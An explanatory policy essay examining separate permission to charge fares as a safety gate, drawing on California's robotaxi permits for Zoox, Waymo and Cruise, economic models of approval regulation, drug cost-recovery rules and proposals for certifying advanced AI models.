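# Permission to earn revenue as a separate gate in staged AI deployment

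## What it means to permit operation but not revenue

In September 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was carrying members of the public around San Francisco in driverless vehicles with no steering wheel, but it could not charge them. It still needed approvals from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to do so, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

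California separates permission to operate from permission to charge, which most businesses get together. An *operating permission* legally allows a firm to use a technology on or among the public, whether or not anyone pays. A *revenue gate* is a rule that requires the firm to get a separate, later permission from a regulator before it may charge. The *unpaid stage* is the period in between, when the firm may operate but not charge.

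When Tesla launched a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area, the CPUC's position, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, was that the company could not carry the public in an autonomous vehicle, paid or unpaid, with or without a safety driver. It could carry paying passengers in ordinary cars driven by a human. Tesla therefore had no operating permission for the new technology, while Zoox had one and was waiting for permission to charge. Waymo, the Alphabet company that dominates the San Francisco market, had been allowed to charge since August 2023.

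A regulator who lets a firm operate but not earn revenue usually wants to learn something about safety in the meantime. How much it can learn depends on *exposure*, the amount of use on which a judgement of safety rests, such as miles driven, patients treated or tasks run. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that by early August 2026, just before Zoox took its first fares, its purpose-built vehicles had driven more than 3 million miles on public roads and carried nearly a million riders in four cities. Waymo's had driven more than 220 million miles. Road deaths are rare per mile, so after 3 million miles a fleet may have a good record on minor collisions while the regulator is still unsure how often its vehicles would kill someone.

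### Four controls that a revenue gate is not

Regulators have other ways to introduce a technology gradually, and a single permit often combines several. Anyone drafting a rule has to distinguish them, because each limits something different.

A cap on fleet size limits how much of the technology is in use, and so directly limits how many people a fault could hurt. In June 2022 the CPUC gave Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, California's first permit to charge for rides with no driver on board. The permit limited Cruise to 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at no more than 30 miles an hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and never in heavy rain or fog. A federal exemption that Zoox received in July 2026 also allows paid rides but, as Smart Cities Dive reported, covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. A revenue gate without a cap discourages growth, because each extra vehicle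 adds expense and brings in no fares, but a firm with a rich parent company can keep adding vehicles for as long as the parent will pay.

Limits on who may use a product are also common in early stages. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reports that when Zoox began driving there in November 2026, it offered rides only to its employees, their families and their friends, with a public waiting list to follow in 2027. The company said it had chosen to start small. Such a limit does not determine the price, since a firm could in principle charge its employees or carry the whole city free. A regulator that relies on the distinction between insiders and the public has to define the public. In a proposed decision that it revised in 2018, the CPUC included journalists and potential investors, so a firm needed a permit even to give them a demonstration ride.

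A pre-market safety test requires a firm to meet a standard before the public uses the product, while a revenue gate lets the public use it first and draws evidence from that use. A regulator can combine them, as the CPUC's 2018 proposal did in a modest way by requiring a firm to attest to at least 30 days of operation on California roads before carrying passengers with a safety driver on board. But the United States has no full federal pre-market test for automated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has only begun to develop performance standards, which it describes as the world's first for autonomous vehicles. In its ruling on Zoox, the agency also acknowledged how limited its authority over such vehicles is, which Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) singled out as the most interesting part.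 A state that puts a revenue gate on robotaxis may therefore be relying on the unpaid stage for evidence that a test would otherwise have provided.

Liability applies after someone is harmed, when a court makes the firm pay. It applies both before and after a firm gets permission to charge, and a passenger who rides free can still be hurt, which is one reason the CPUC's 2018 proposal required insurance from firms that could not charge. Public enforcement often follows harm too. In January 2026 a Waymo vehicle struck a nine-year-old near a Santa Monica school, causing minor injuries. Federal investigations followed, nearly two years after state regulators had approved paid driverless service in the area. The prospect of paying damages gives a firm a reason to be careful, but does not by itself require the firm to show a regulator anything before harm occurs.

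A regulator could also allow fares during the pilot stage and still require a firm to show it is ready before full deployment, though California did not choose this approach. In comments published by the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), the city welcomed two checks that the CPUC proposed for the deployment stage in October 2020. The CPUC would have to approve each firm's application, and the application would have to include a passenger safety plan. Both checks could work just as well if passengers had paid for the earlier rides. A gate on deployment alone is therefore the obvious alternative to compare with a revenue gate.

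### The claim and the objections

One argument for a revenue gate is that it gives a firm a reason to gather and share evidence of safety. Each month of waiting costs the firm a month of income, so it should be willing to spend money on whatever shortens the wait. This works only if the regulator's decision depends on the evidence. The other argument is that permission is easier to refuse before a firm has income, because fewer people depend on approval. If a regulator shuts down a paid service, customers, employees and investors all lose something and can be expected to object.

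California explained its fare ban differently. The DMV's rules already barred fees for rides in test vehicles, and the CPUC also reasoned that free rides would set the pilot apart from ordinary transport, making passengers "more mindful of their experiences" and their feedback better. This reasoning is about how riders behave, so the argument that withholding income makes a company more forthcoming needs evidence from elsewhere.

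Zoox's behaviour in 2026 fits that argument only in part. The company had to submit documents to a regulator before it could charge, and NHTSA's (2026) published record of the exemption lists an owner's manual, an airbag label and other appendices to the petition. But Zoox published its method for deciding that the vehicle was safe only in August, after it had received the federal exemption. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the method rests on the company's own assumptions and is not an independent certification, though it gives outsiders something to examine. Zoox was still waiting for permission to charge in California at that point and so still had a regulator to persuade, which means the timing does not settle whether the gate forced publication.

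The simplest of critics' three main objections to revenue gates is that free use differs from paid use, so evidence from one may not carry over to the other. In comments asking the CPUC to lift the fare ban, the ride-hailing company Lyft (2020) gave the hypothetical example of a car so cautious that the trip takes longer than expected. A paying passenger might complain, while one riding free "might be more forgiving and stay silent." The CPUC had predicted the reverse, and neither side offered data. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, took much the same view as Lyft when Zoox was about to start charging: "It's different when it's free vs. when the customer is going to pay" (The Next Web, *Zoox will start charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas*).

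For safety, the kind of trip may matter more than the passenger's mood. When Zoox expanded its free programme in San Francisco in June 2026, it added rides to eight restaurants and to landmarks such as the Ferry Building. A clean record on these trips is encouraging, but a paid service also has to handle early commutes and any other trips people will pay for. A regulator would want to know how closely the free trips resemble paid ones before treating their miles as the same exposure to risk.

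Another objection is that a firm without income will gather less evidence. Lyft argued that fares would pay for part of the testing, and that banning them favours companies with more money over those with better technology. It had taken its own first public pilots to Nevada and Arizona, and it named Waymo, Uber and several others that had also concentrated on states other than California. Lyft had an obvious interest in the outcome, and its list shows where companies went but not why. In the same filing, Lyft complained about California's reporting requirements and its ban on shared driverless rides, either of which could have helped to drive pilots away. Zoox carried nearly a million people without charging them, so an unpaid stage can produce exposure. But Zoox is owned by Amazon, and Lyft expected firms with that kind of backing to cope, so its success is weak evidence of how a small company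 would fare.

The remaining objection to the incentive argument is that firms seek rewards other than money. The CPUC acknowledged in 2018 that a company giving free rides may still gain from rider feedback and public brand recognition. Zoox has used its unpaid stage in San Francisco to build brand recognition, with a downtown storefront where people can look inside the vehicles, festival sponsorships and partnerships with restaurants. The more a firm can gain without charging fares, the less pressure the gate puts on it.

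This also weakens the argument from timing. Riders form habits and local businesses form partnerships before anyone pays. Investors also commit money early. Funk (2026) reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* that Amazon paid $1.2 billion for Zoox and hopes to eventually build up to 10,000 robotaxis a year. Refusing permission to charge after a long unpaid stage is probably still easier than closing a paid service, but it is likely to cause some difficulty.

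### Robotaxis, drugs and AI models

In California, the DMV decides whether an autonomous vehicle may be on the road, and the CPUC regulates the carriage of passengers. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, sets out this division. A firm first obtains a pilot permit, which lets it carry passengers but not charge them, and later a deployment permit, which lets it collect fares. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes a version of each permit for vehicles with a safety driver ("drivered") and without one ("driverless"). The CPUC (2026) restated the split in an August letter approving a filing by Waymo. Vehicles that lack standard controls, such as Zoox's, also need a federal exemption from NHTSA before they can enter commercial service.

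In the United States, a company may supply a drug before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, either in clinical trials or to seriously ill patients outside them under what the FDA calls expanded access. The company needs the FDA's permission to charge at that stage, and it can generally recover only certain costs, with no profit. The FDA explains these rules in its guidance *Charging for Investigational Drugs Under an IND* (2024), where IND stands for investigational new drug application. Once the FDA approves the drug, the company can sell it for profit. Drug law therefore has a middle position, charging only to recover costs, that California's robotaxi permits lack.

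In a staged release, the developer of an AI model gives it to a small group of users first and to larger groups later, watching for problems along the way. The developer usually decides on the stages and can charge users at any of them. A staged release therefore limits who may use the model, and it becomes a revenue gate only if someone with authority over the developer also forbids charging.

The ideal test of whether barring revenue improves safety evidence would compare similar firms, some allowed to charge and some not. California's pilot can't provide this comparison because it banned fares for every participant. Researchers must instead rely on theory, legal records, operating data (much of it from the companies themselves) and comparisons between places or industries. Even comparisons between neighbouring states need care. In 2020 Lyft cited Nevada as a state that did not regulate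 fares during testing, but Zoox's rides in Las Vegas stayed free until August 2026 because the company first needed a federal exemption and then had to meet Nevada's own requirements for paid service.

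## Deciding whether a revenue gate will produce safety evidence

Withholding income could make a firm more willing to gather evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a product would earn $100 million, and a $3 million safety study has a 20% chance of revealing a fault that ends sales.

If the law already allows sales, a voluntary study has an expected cost of $23 million (3 + 0.2 × 100), because the firm pays $3 million for the study and has a 20% chance of losing $100 million in income. If sales depend on the study, the study has an expected gain of $77 million (0.8 × 100 − 3). The results differ because a firm that skips the study earns $100 million in the first case and nothing in the second.

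| What the firm does | Expected earnings if sales are already allowed ($ million) | Expected earnings if sales depend on the study ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs no study | 100 | 0 |
| Runs the study and reports any fault | 77 | 77 |
| Runs the study and hides any fault | 97 | 97 |

The bottom row shows that once the firm has found a fault, it can gain up to $100 million by hiding it under either rule, because an honest report would end sales. The gate therefore rewards a firm for producing evidence but not for reporting it truthfully. It could even make concealment more common, because firms that would otherwise have run no study may now find faults and hide them.

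*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) proves a general version of the first part. In its model, a firm pays for tests before it introduces a product, then earns a steady income for as long as the product stays on the market. Without regulation, the firm runs no tests, introduces the product immediately and never withdraws it. The result is this stark because the model assumes that customers do not react to bad news, so the firm earns the same from a harmful product as from a safe one. The model also assumes that test results become public, so the firm cannot hide a fault.

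### Adding losses, competitors and liability

The same arithmetic would apply if the law kept the product from the public until the firm finished its study. Under a revenue gate, the firm can use a free public service as part of the study, but must pay for it. Suppose the service must run for a year and loses $2 million a month. The expected gain falls from $77 million to $53 million. Finishing a month sooner saves $2 million, so operating losses give the firm more reason to hurry but less reason to take part at all. If the unpaid stage lasted more than about 38 months, the firm would do better not to start.

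Losses can also make a firm stop a study early. Suppose poor early results raise the chance of a fault to 80%, with a year of service left. The firm now expects $20 million in revenue and $24 million in further losses, so it stops. But a safe product might also be worth $50 million to the public, beyond what the firm could earn from it. The 20% chance that the product is safe adds $10 million to the expected value of finishing the study, for a total of $30 million. This is more than the $24 million in expected losses, so the firm has stopped too early from society's point of view.

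The gate becomes weaker once a small firm runs out of cash. A firm with $15 million can pay for the study and six months of service, but not for the full year. The project is still worth $53 million in expectation, so the firm could look for investors, but they would have to judge the product's safety before the evidence was complete. If they refuse, the regulator never gets the full evidence. If they make their money conditional on good early results, the firm has another reason to hide bad ones. This is the mechanism behind Lyft's complaint that a fare ban favours companies with more money.

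A rich parent company can cover the losses, which makes the gate more likely to produce a finished study. But if the publicity and data from the unpaid service are worth $2 million a month to the parent, they offset the operating loss. Waiting then only delays the firm's income, so the gate is weaker even though exposure keeps growing.

A rival who enters first also has mixed effects. Suppose its arrival would cut the product's revenue from $100 million to $40 million. The firm's expected gain after a year of losses would then fall from $53 million to $5 million, so being first is worth $48 million. Before anyone has entered, this gives the firm a stronger reason to pass the gate quickly, but it also discourages testing beyond the minimum. Once the rival has entered, the gate is a weaker incentive, because a small increase in costs would make the firm abandon the attempt. Waymo's competitors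 in San Francisco are in a similar position.

Liability for harm makes the gate less necessary if the firm can pay. Suppose a firm that sells a faulty product must pay damages. Even without a gate, it would run the $3 million study if damages would exceed $115 million, because at a 20% risk its expected damages would be more than the study's expected cost of $23 million. But if the firm can pay only from its $100 million of sales revenue, its expected damages are at most $20 million, so it would still prefer not to test, and the gate is still useful.

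Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model limited liability in the same way, with payments that cannot exceed sales revenue. They find that making developers pay for harm afterwards then no longer gives the best outcome for society, while limited testing followed by a regulator's decision still does. Under their assumption, a firm with no assets and no revenue could not compensate anyone it harmed during the unpaid stage, so anyone drafting a revenue gate needs to require insurance or a parent company guarantee.

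Liability can also discourage firms from hiding faults, which the gate alone does not do. A firm that hides a known fault to earn $100 million, and then pays $120 million in damages, loses $20 million by hiding it. But this depends on whether victims can connect the harm to the product. If they succeed only half the time, expected damages fall to $60 million and hiding the fault becomes profitable again.

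However, there is a case against relying heavily on liability. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Henry and colleagues' advice depends on how much a safe product would benefit the public in ways that the firm cannot turn into income. When those benefits are large, as they might be for a vaccine, they recommend removing liability and setting lenient standards so that the firm keeps testing. When the benefits are small, they recommend keeping liability to discourage excessive testing. A regulator has to estimate these benefits before it can apply the advice, and the maker of a new product has an incentive to exaggerate them.

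### How much evidence to demand

A regulator also has to decide how convincing the evidence must be. Henry and Ottaviani study this in *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), using a model the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. A firm and a regulator start with the same estimate of how likely a product is to be good. The firm pays for research, and each result raises or lowers their shared estimate. The regulator wants to approve the product only if it is good, but the firm wants approval either way.

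The regulator's break-even point depends on the size of the potential benefits and harms. Suppose a safe product would bring the public $50 million in benefits and an unsafe one would cost it $450 million. Approval breaks even when the chance of safety is 90%, because 0.9 × 50 equals 0.1 × 450. If the firm may apply only once and the regulator must decide on the evidence it receives, the firm stops its research as soon as the believed chance of safety reaches 90%.

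A regulator that can keep asking for more evidence will set a higher threshold for approval, because it values the information and does not pay for the research. The firm then faces a longer and more expensive path to approval, so it gives up sooner when early results are poor. As a result, the regulator learns more about products with promising early results and less about doubtful ones.

Henry and Ottaviani prove that the regulator and the firm both do at least as well if the regulator commits to a standard before research starts. The best standard is typically above the break-even point but below the level the regulator would otherwise require. The slightly lower standard encourages the firm to continue research after bad results, and the extra research is worth more to the regulator than the strictness it gives up. A revenue gate that doesn't state the required evidence loses this advantage,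 and a firm losing $2 million a month can't tell how long the losses will last.

Another of their results counts against strict gates in general. If research were free and delay harmless, a regulator committed to a standard would get the best outcome for society. When research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, society can be better off if the regulator must decide on the evidence that the firm chooses to submit. This loses fewer good products but lets more harmful ones through. Their measure of social benefit includes the firm's profit, so a regulator concerned only with passengers or patients would not always agree. Still, the result is a reason to keep an unpaid stage short if it is expensive to run.

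The main model assumes that the public sees all the research. Henry and Ottaviani note that the outcome would be the same if only the firm saw the results but could prove them to the regulator, as long as the regulator could observe how long the research had lasted. If a regulator knows that a firm tested for twelve months and receives only six months of results, it can assume the rest were bad. An earlier version of the paper (Henry and Ottaviani 2014) also allows the firm to withhold information strategically. A gate should therefore require the regulator to count miles, patients or tasks independently, which would expose missing records but not falsified ones.

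### Letting a firm charge during testing

The model by Guerreiro and colleagues comes closest to a staged release. A developer can sell an AI system to a limited number of users in one period as a test, and everyone sees any results before the decision on whether to release it widely in the next. More testers make the test more likely to reveal something, but each extra tester adds less than the one before. If 10,000 testers would be certain to produce information, one version of the formula gives a 50% chance with 2,500 testers and 10% with 100.

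The best policy in the model is to cap the number of testers when the risk is high, then approve the system or order its withdrawal based on the results. Developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each one is. A cap therefore works better than the simple taxes studied, because it restrains every developer, whereas the effect of a tax depends on each developer's beliefs.

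In this model, testers pay, but the price doesn't affect total welfare because it only moves money from users to the developer. Without regulation, the model's developer tests on too many people, and a tax on each sale during the test makes the test smaller. A ban on charging would remove the whole price, so it should also make the test smaller, though the paper doesn't examine such a ban. This supports Lyft's claim that a firm without fares will test less, at least if the developer doesn't benefit from its testers in other ways.

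The model's recommendation has changed with its assumptions. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was sufficient. Testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap. The 2026 version combines testing with approval based on the results, and reaches the best outcome without liability. Both versions imply that testing needs to be combined with another measure, but they provide little basis for choosing between liability and approval in a particular industry.

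To compare a revenue gate with a paid pilot, suppose the firm in the earlier illustration could earn $10 million in fares from a small pilot and a further $100 million with full permission. It still needs the study to get the $100 million. If finding a fault would also end the pilot, the study puts the $10 million at risk, and the expected gain from the study falls from $77 million to $75 million. Allowing fares therefore barely weakens the incentive to run the study, and the fares cover part of the cost of testing.

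If the pilot can grow without limit, a firm can run its whole business under a pilot permit and gains nothing from full permission, so a study again has an expected cost of $23 million. A revenue gate therefore adds most when a regulator cannot limit the size of the pilot.

### Learning from use or from waiting

An unpaid stage is useful only if operating the technology reveals something about its safety. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes for simplicity that operating it reveals nothing. In the paper's model, a new technology may lead to a disaster, and people become more confident that it won't with each year that passes without one, however many industries have adopted it. In the numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After ten years without one, the estimated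 chance falls to about 13%.

They conclude that adoption should be gradual, because some industries could not switch back after a disaster. In their example, full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, since a more capable technology would also do more damage. They show that a regulator can improve on unrestricted adoption by letting low-risk industries adopt freely and making high-risk ones wait. But they assume that a regulator can learn as much by waiting as by observing early use, so a fleet of free robotaxis would give it no extra evidence. They acknowledge that early use may help people learn, and suggest studying this in future work.

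Gans assumes that people learn from adoption itself. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary, such learning can justify faster adoption when adoption is reversible. For robotaxis, Gans's assumption seems closer to the truth, since a fleet has to operate before there are any collisions to study. Whether the decision is reversible is harder to say, because a regulator can suspend a permit in a day but cannot undo an injury. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, consider activities whose effects become clearer only after they have begun, when undoing them is costly. A revenue gate is an attempt to learn from use before stopping becomes too costly.

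### Approval rules for advanced AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed proposal for approval regulation of the most capable AI models. Under this kind of regulation, a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of safety experiments. The proposal borrows from the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of aircraft types. A developer would need permission to begin training a model with more than a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The regulator would check the results before allowing deployment, and could attach conditions.

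Two of the difficulties that *Certified Safe* identifies are writing a list of requirements that covers everything important and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. Economic models usually leave out this work by assuming that research produces informative results. Another difficulty is that a developer might deploy a model inside its own company without permission. A ban on charging customers would not restrict internal use, which may be valuable to the developer even without sales.

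*Certified Safe* supports its choice of the FAA by pointing out that American commercial aviation had only two fatalities between 2010 and 2024. Henry and colleagues, however, describe aircraft certification as fairly lenient, and cite a 2015 government audit in which one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. They also think the threat of liability accounts for much of aviation's safety. The American figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which involved an aircraft the FAA had certified. Aviation's safety record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much approval contributed to it.

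None of these works models revenue separately from permission to operate. In both of Henry and Ottaviani's approval models, including the one with Loseto, the firm's reward comes with approval or market entry. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms start profiting when they adopt the technology, and in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, developers can charge their testers. *Certified Safe* treats deployment and sale as subject to a regulator's joint approval. The theory gives good support for making some valuable permission depend on evidence, but the case for letting the public use a product free in the meantime needs other support.

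### When a gate is worth having

A regulator should first ask whether the firm would test adequately without a gate. If the firm could pay for the harm it caused, and courts could reliably trace that harm to it, a gate may add only delay. The case for a gate is stronger when the firm has few assets or is much more optimistic about its product than the regulator is.

The missing evidence must also be evidence that only public use can supply. If a test track or a laboratory could supply it, the regulator should require that test before allowing public use. The risk during the unpaid stage has to be acceptable too, which will often require a separate cap on the number of vehicles or users.

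The expected reward must be larger than the cost of earning it. A regulator can check this by multiplying the chance of passing by the later revenue and comparing that with the cost of the study plus operating losses. It should repeat the calculation for the smallest firm it hopes to keep in the market and check whether that firm could raise the cash. If only a subsidiary of a company like Amazon could afford to finish the stage, the regulator should shorten it or let firms charge some fees. The cost depends largely on how much exposure the stage needs, which is a statistical question.

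The regulator must base its decision to allow charging on the evidence, using a standard it has announced in advance. It also needs penalties for concealment and its own access to the records, as became clear when Cruise withheld crash information from its regulators. The regulator should get the studies it most needs before revenue begins, because a company that is already selling has much less reason to finish an unwelcome study. This is a known risk of accelerated approval for drugs, where sales begin before a required confirmatory trial is finished.

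Even if all these conditions hold, a paid pilot with a strict cap may produce the same evidence at less cost to the firm. A revenue gate is better if a regulator cannot enforce such a cap, or if even a capped pilot would earn enough that the firm would be content to stay in it.

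## Putting the permissions in order: robotaxis in California and under federal law

A company that wants to sell robotaxi rides in California needs permits from two state agencies. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The CPUC controls fares but does not judge how well the vehicle drives. It issues four permits for carrying passengers, two that forbid fares and two that allow them. If the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, NHTSA can also ban fares.

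### The DMV's permits

A company testing with a safety driver may drive anywhere in the state. To test without a driver, it needs a driverless testing permit, which restricts it to an *operational design domain*: the areas, road types, speeds and weather that the manufacturer designed the vehicle for. According to the CPUC, the DMV publishes these limits for driverless testing and for deployment, but publishes only a list of companies for testing with a driver. The DMV's ban on fees in test vehicles covers both kinds of testing.

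A company needs the DMV's deployment permit to charge fares. The CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) quotes two of the DMV's conditions at the time. The DMV had to agree that the technology was designed to obey traffic law within its domain, and the manufacturer had to have tested the vehicles and be satisfied that they were safe. The testing condition relies on the manufacturer's own judgement. But the DMV must also be satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk of accident or injury, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a staff letter approving an expansion of Waymo's service. A company has to apply to the DMV again to deploy in new areas.

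In April 2026, the DMV adopted regulations that open the state's roads to heavy autonomous trucks and expand safety requirements for every class of autonomous vehicle, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the regulations require up to 500,000 miles of testing, plus safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a vehicle is safe. The CPUC's pilots have required only 30 days of operation before passengers board. Most of the pressure to accumulate driving experience therefore comes from the DMV, and a company would face it even if the CPUC let every company charge fares from the first day.

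### The CPUC's passenger permits

A robotaxi company must first hold a charter-party carrier permit, California's licence for limousines and similar hired transport. The permit comes with ordinary duties such as insuring and maintaining the vehicles. The company then needs one of four permits specific to autonomous vehicles.

| CPUC permit | DMV permit needed | Who may ride | Fares | What the company must show or file |
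|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Testing with a driver | The public, with a test operator always on board | No | 30 days of operation with a driver |
| Driverless pilot | Driverless testing | The public, but strangers may not share a ride | No | 30 days of driverless operation and a passenger safety plan |
| Drivered deployment | Deployment | The public, with a safety driver on board | Yes | The DMV deployment permit, but no passenger safety plan |
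| Driverless deployment | Deployment | The public, including strangers sharing a ride | Yes | The DMV deployment permit, a passenger safety plan and an application on which the commissioners vote |

California therefore requires separate permission to charge fares for rides with a safety driver and for driverless rides. A company can charge for rides with a safety driver while it tests driverless rides that are free to passengers.

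A company can also be further along with one agency than with the other. Future Transport-News reports that Nuro, which is preparing a robotaxi service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, is one of five companies with a DMV permit for driverless testing and a CPUC permit for drivered pilots. These permits let Nuro test empty cars without a driver, but it must put a test operator in any car that carries the public.

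The passenger safety plan covers the safety of people in and around the car when there is no driver to help them. The company has to explain how it will deal with hostile people, help passengers find the right vehicle and answer their calls during a ride. These measures must also work for passengers with disabilities. If strangers will share rides, the plan must cover assault and harassment. The plan is useful, but a good one isn't evidence that the car drives well.

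The data that companies originally reported to the CPUC have a similar emphasis. Under the 2018 rules, a pilot company filed quarterly figures for each vehicle's passenger miles, miles driven to pickups and waiting time between trips. It also reported how many passengers each trip carried and how many requests for accessible rides it met. For deployment, the 2020 decision added pickup and drop-off areas, service to disadvantaged communities, fuel type and contact with disability advocates. Companies also had to report complaints and incidents connected with shared rides, including any money they paid out. The CPUC revised the reporting rules for all its programmes in November 2024.

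A regulator can learn a lot from these reports about who is getting rides and how many miles the cars drive empty. Neither the 2018 list nor the 2020 additions include a general record of collisions, which went to the DMV. Anyone copying this design would need to make sure the agency deciding on fares sees the crash record or, as California does, accept the other agency's permit as a substitute.

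### Why the CPUC barred fares and then allowed them

The CPUC barred fares in 2018 to get better feedback from passengers, but began to reconsider the following year. In October 2019 it held a workshop with the DMV, and in December it asked companies, cities and campaign groups whether it had gathered enough information to allow fares, with or without a safety driver.

The companies argued that the CPUC should allow fares. Waymo cited more than 444,000 miles of passenger service, and argued with Cruise and Zoox that the pilot already included enough different kinds of company. Cruise and the self-driving developer Aurora said paid rides would give the CPUC data and feedback representative of real service. Lyft and Zoox wanted fares to help cover their operating costs. Some companies added that fares would not weaken any safety standard, since companies would still have to satisfy both agencies.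 Waymo also argued that the case for fares was the same with or without a driver, so the CPUC should allow them for both kinds of service at the same time.

Los Angeles's transportation department and San Francisco's two transport agencies disagreed, arguing that a testing period should serve safety and other public goals rather than bring in revenue. If the CPUC allowed fares, Los Angeles wanted it to spend the money on accessibility and equity programmes. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance feared that fares would encourage companies to deploy at scale before anyone understood the effects. The taxi workers had jobs to protect, but their argument about growth is sound for a paid pilot with no size limit. A cap on fleet size would have addressed that objection directly, whether or not companies could charge fares.

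San Francisco's agencies opposed fares in comments filed in January 2020, but in February they suggested letting companies collect fares where the local government had agreed. They also outlined a "Path to Deployment", which they later summarised in SFMTA and SFCTA's *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2020). Under this plan, companies could charge fares during the pilot but would have to show some measured achievement against the CPUC's goals before receiving a deployment permit.

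Under the CPUC's rules, a company collects no fares during the pilot and can then move to deployment without showing any particular result in service. San Francisco's proposal would have let the company earn some income early but required results before it could expand. By the theory in the previous section, San Francisco's version looks better, provided that the paid pilot stayed small.

The agencies' proposed Path to Deployment also had gaps. The DMV banned fees in test vehicles, so the CPUC could not have allowed paid pilots with those vehicles by itself. The agencies also had no finished set of targets. By November 2020 they had stopped pressing for the proposal and expected the CPUC to work out metrics and targets in later proceedings.

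The CPUC rejected both ideas. It thought local approval would give each city a "veto power" and leave companies with conflicting rules between cities. It adopted four goals: passenger safety, wider access (including for people with disabilities), better transport for disadvantaged communities, and lower emissions. But a company did not have to make progress on any of them to get a deployment permit. San Francisco's agencies complained that this made the goals mere statements of principle. The CPUC also left out a goal the agencies had wanted for street safety, which would have covered pedestrians and cyclists.

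In November 2020 the CPUC created the two deployment programmes and allowed fares in both. It explained briefly that the drivered pilot had grown to seven companies with different business models and vehicles that had together driven more than 600,000 miles. The CPUC described the pilot as "at an inflection point" and paid service as the appropriate next step. It left the initial safety of the vehicle to the DMV.

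All of those miles came from cars with a safety driver. The CPUC had not yet issued any driverless pilot permits when it created a programme for charging passengers for driverless rides. The decision was less reckless because no company could use the new programme without a DMV deployment permit, and the first permit to charge for driverless rides came only in June 2022. But evidence from the unpaid stage cannot have justified driverless fares, because that stage had produced no evidence about driverless rides.

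The CPUC also reused its 2018 reasoning in an odd way. In 2018 it banned fares because free rides differ from paid ones. In 2020 it cited the same difference as a reason to allow fares, since the public could learn only so much about a paid service from free rides. The two positions are compatible if the pilot had already produced the intended feedback. The CPUC did say that passengers had been able to comment, but when it explained its decision on fares, it cited no specific comments or any changes companies had made in response. This record doesn't show whether the fare ban improved feedback.

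San Francisco's agencies applied for a rehearing. The CPUC modified the decision in May 2021 but kept the split between free pilots and paid deployment.

### Passing the gate in practice

To charge for driverless rides, a company submits a Tier 3 advice letter to the CPUC. Staff review it and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote. Cruise filed its letter in November 2021 and waited about seven months. Waymo filed in December 2022 and waited eight months.

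Expanding afterwards is easier. A company whose operational changes affect its passenger safety plan files a Tier 2 letter, which staff can approve without a vote if the change falls within what the commissioners have already authorised. Staff approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles in six weeks in early 2024, and the commissioners upheld the approval after protests. Staff approved its expansion to San José in under eight weeks in 2025. Approval of the latest expansion, which covers more of northern and southern California and adds a new vehicle, took from January to August 2026.

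The response to objections to that expansion shows how narrow the review is. San Diego's public transport agency warned that stalled Waymo cars could block buses and trolley tracks, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, and asked for cities to have a say. CPUC staff ruled that these were objections to general policy, which the commissioners had already settled, and that safe operation on the road was a matter for the DMV. The staff did ask Waymo for more information about rider safety during major disruptions and about how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars. San Diego's concern may have influenced these requests, but they covered only passengers.

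A California appeal court took the same view in 2025. It upheld Waymo's permit to charge for driverless rides because the company's application met the requirements in the CPUC's earlier decision, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A regulator that leaves a safety measure out of its requirements will therefore find it difficult to refuse a company later for lacking it.

### Zoox and the federal exemptions

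Zoox also had to overcome a federal ban on charging fares. Federal safety standards assume a human driver, and Zoox's vehicle does not meet some of them. In June 2025 the company asked NHTSA for permission to demonstrate its vehicles on public roads, and NHTSA agreed in August. The agency had used this power for years to admit vehicles from abroad, including 347 automated ones between 2016 and 2024, and had only recently extended it to vehicles built in the United States.

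NHTSA's (2025) letter to Zoox ruled out "revenue-generating fares" without giving a reason. The rest of the letter reads like a plan for collecting safety evidence. Zoox could run only 50 vehicles at a time until it had filed a report on a full month of operation, supplied some further measurements and met with the agency. Its vehicles could drive at up to 25 miles an hour in San Francisco and 45 around Las Vegas. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty, ready to make any vehicle stop or pull over.

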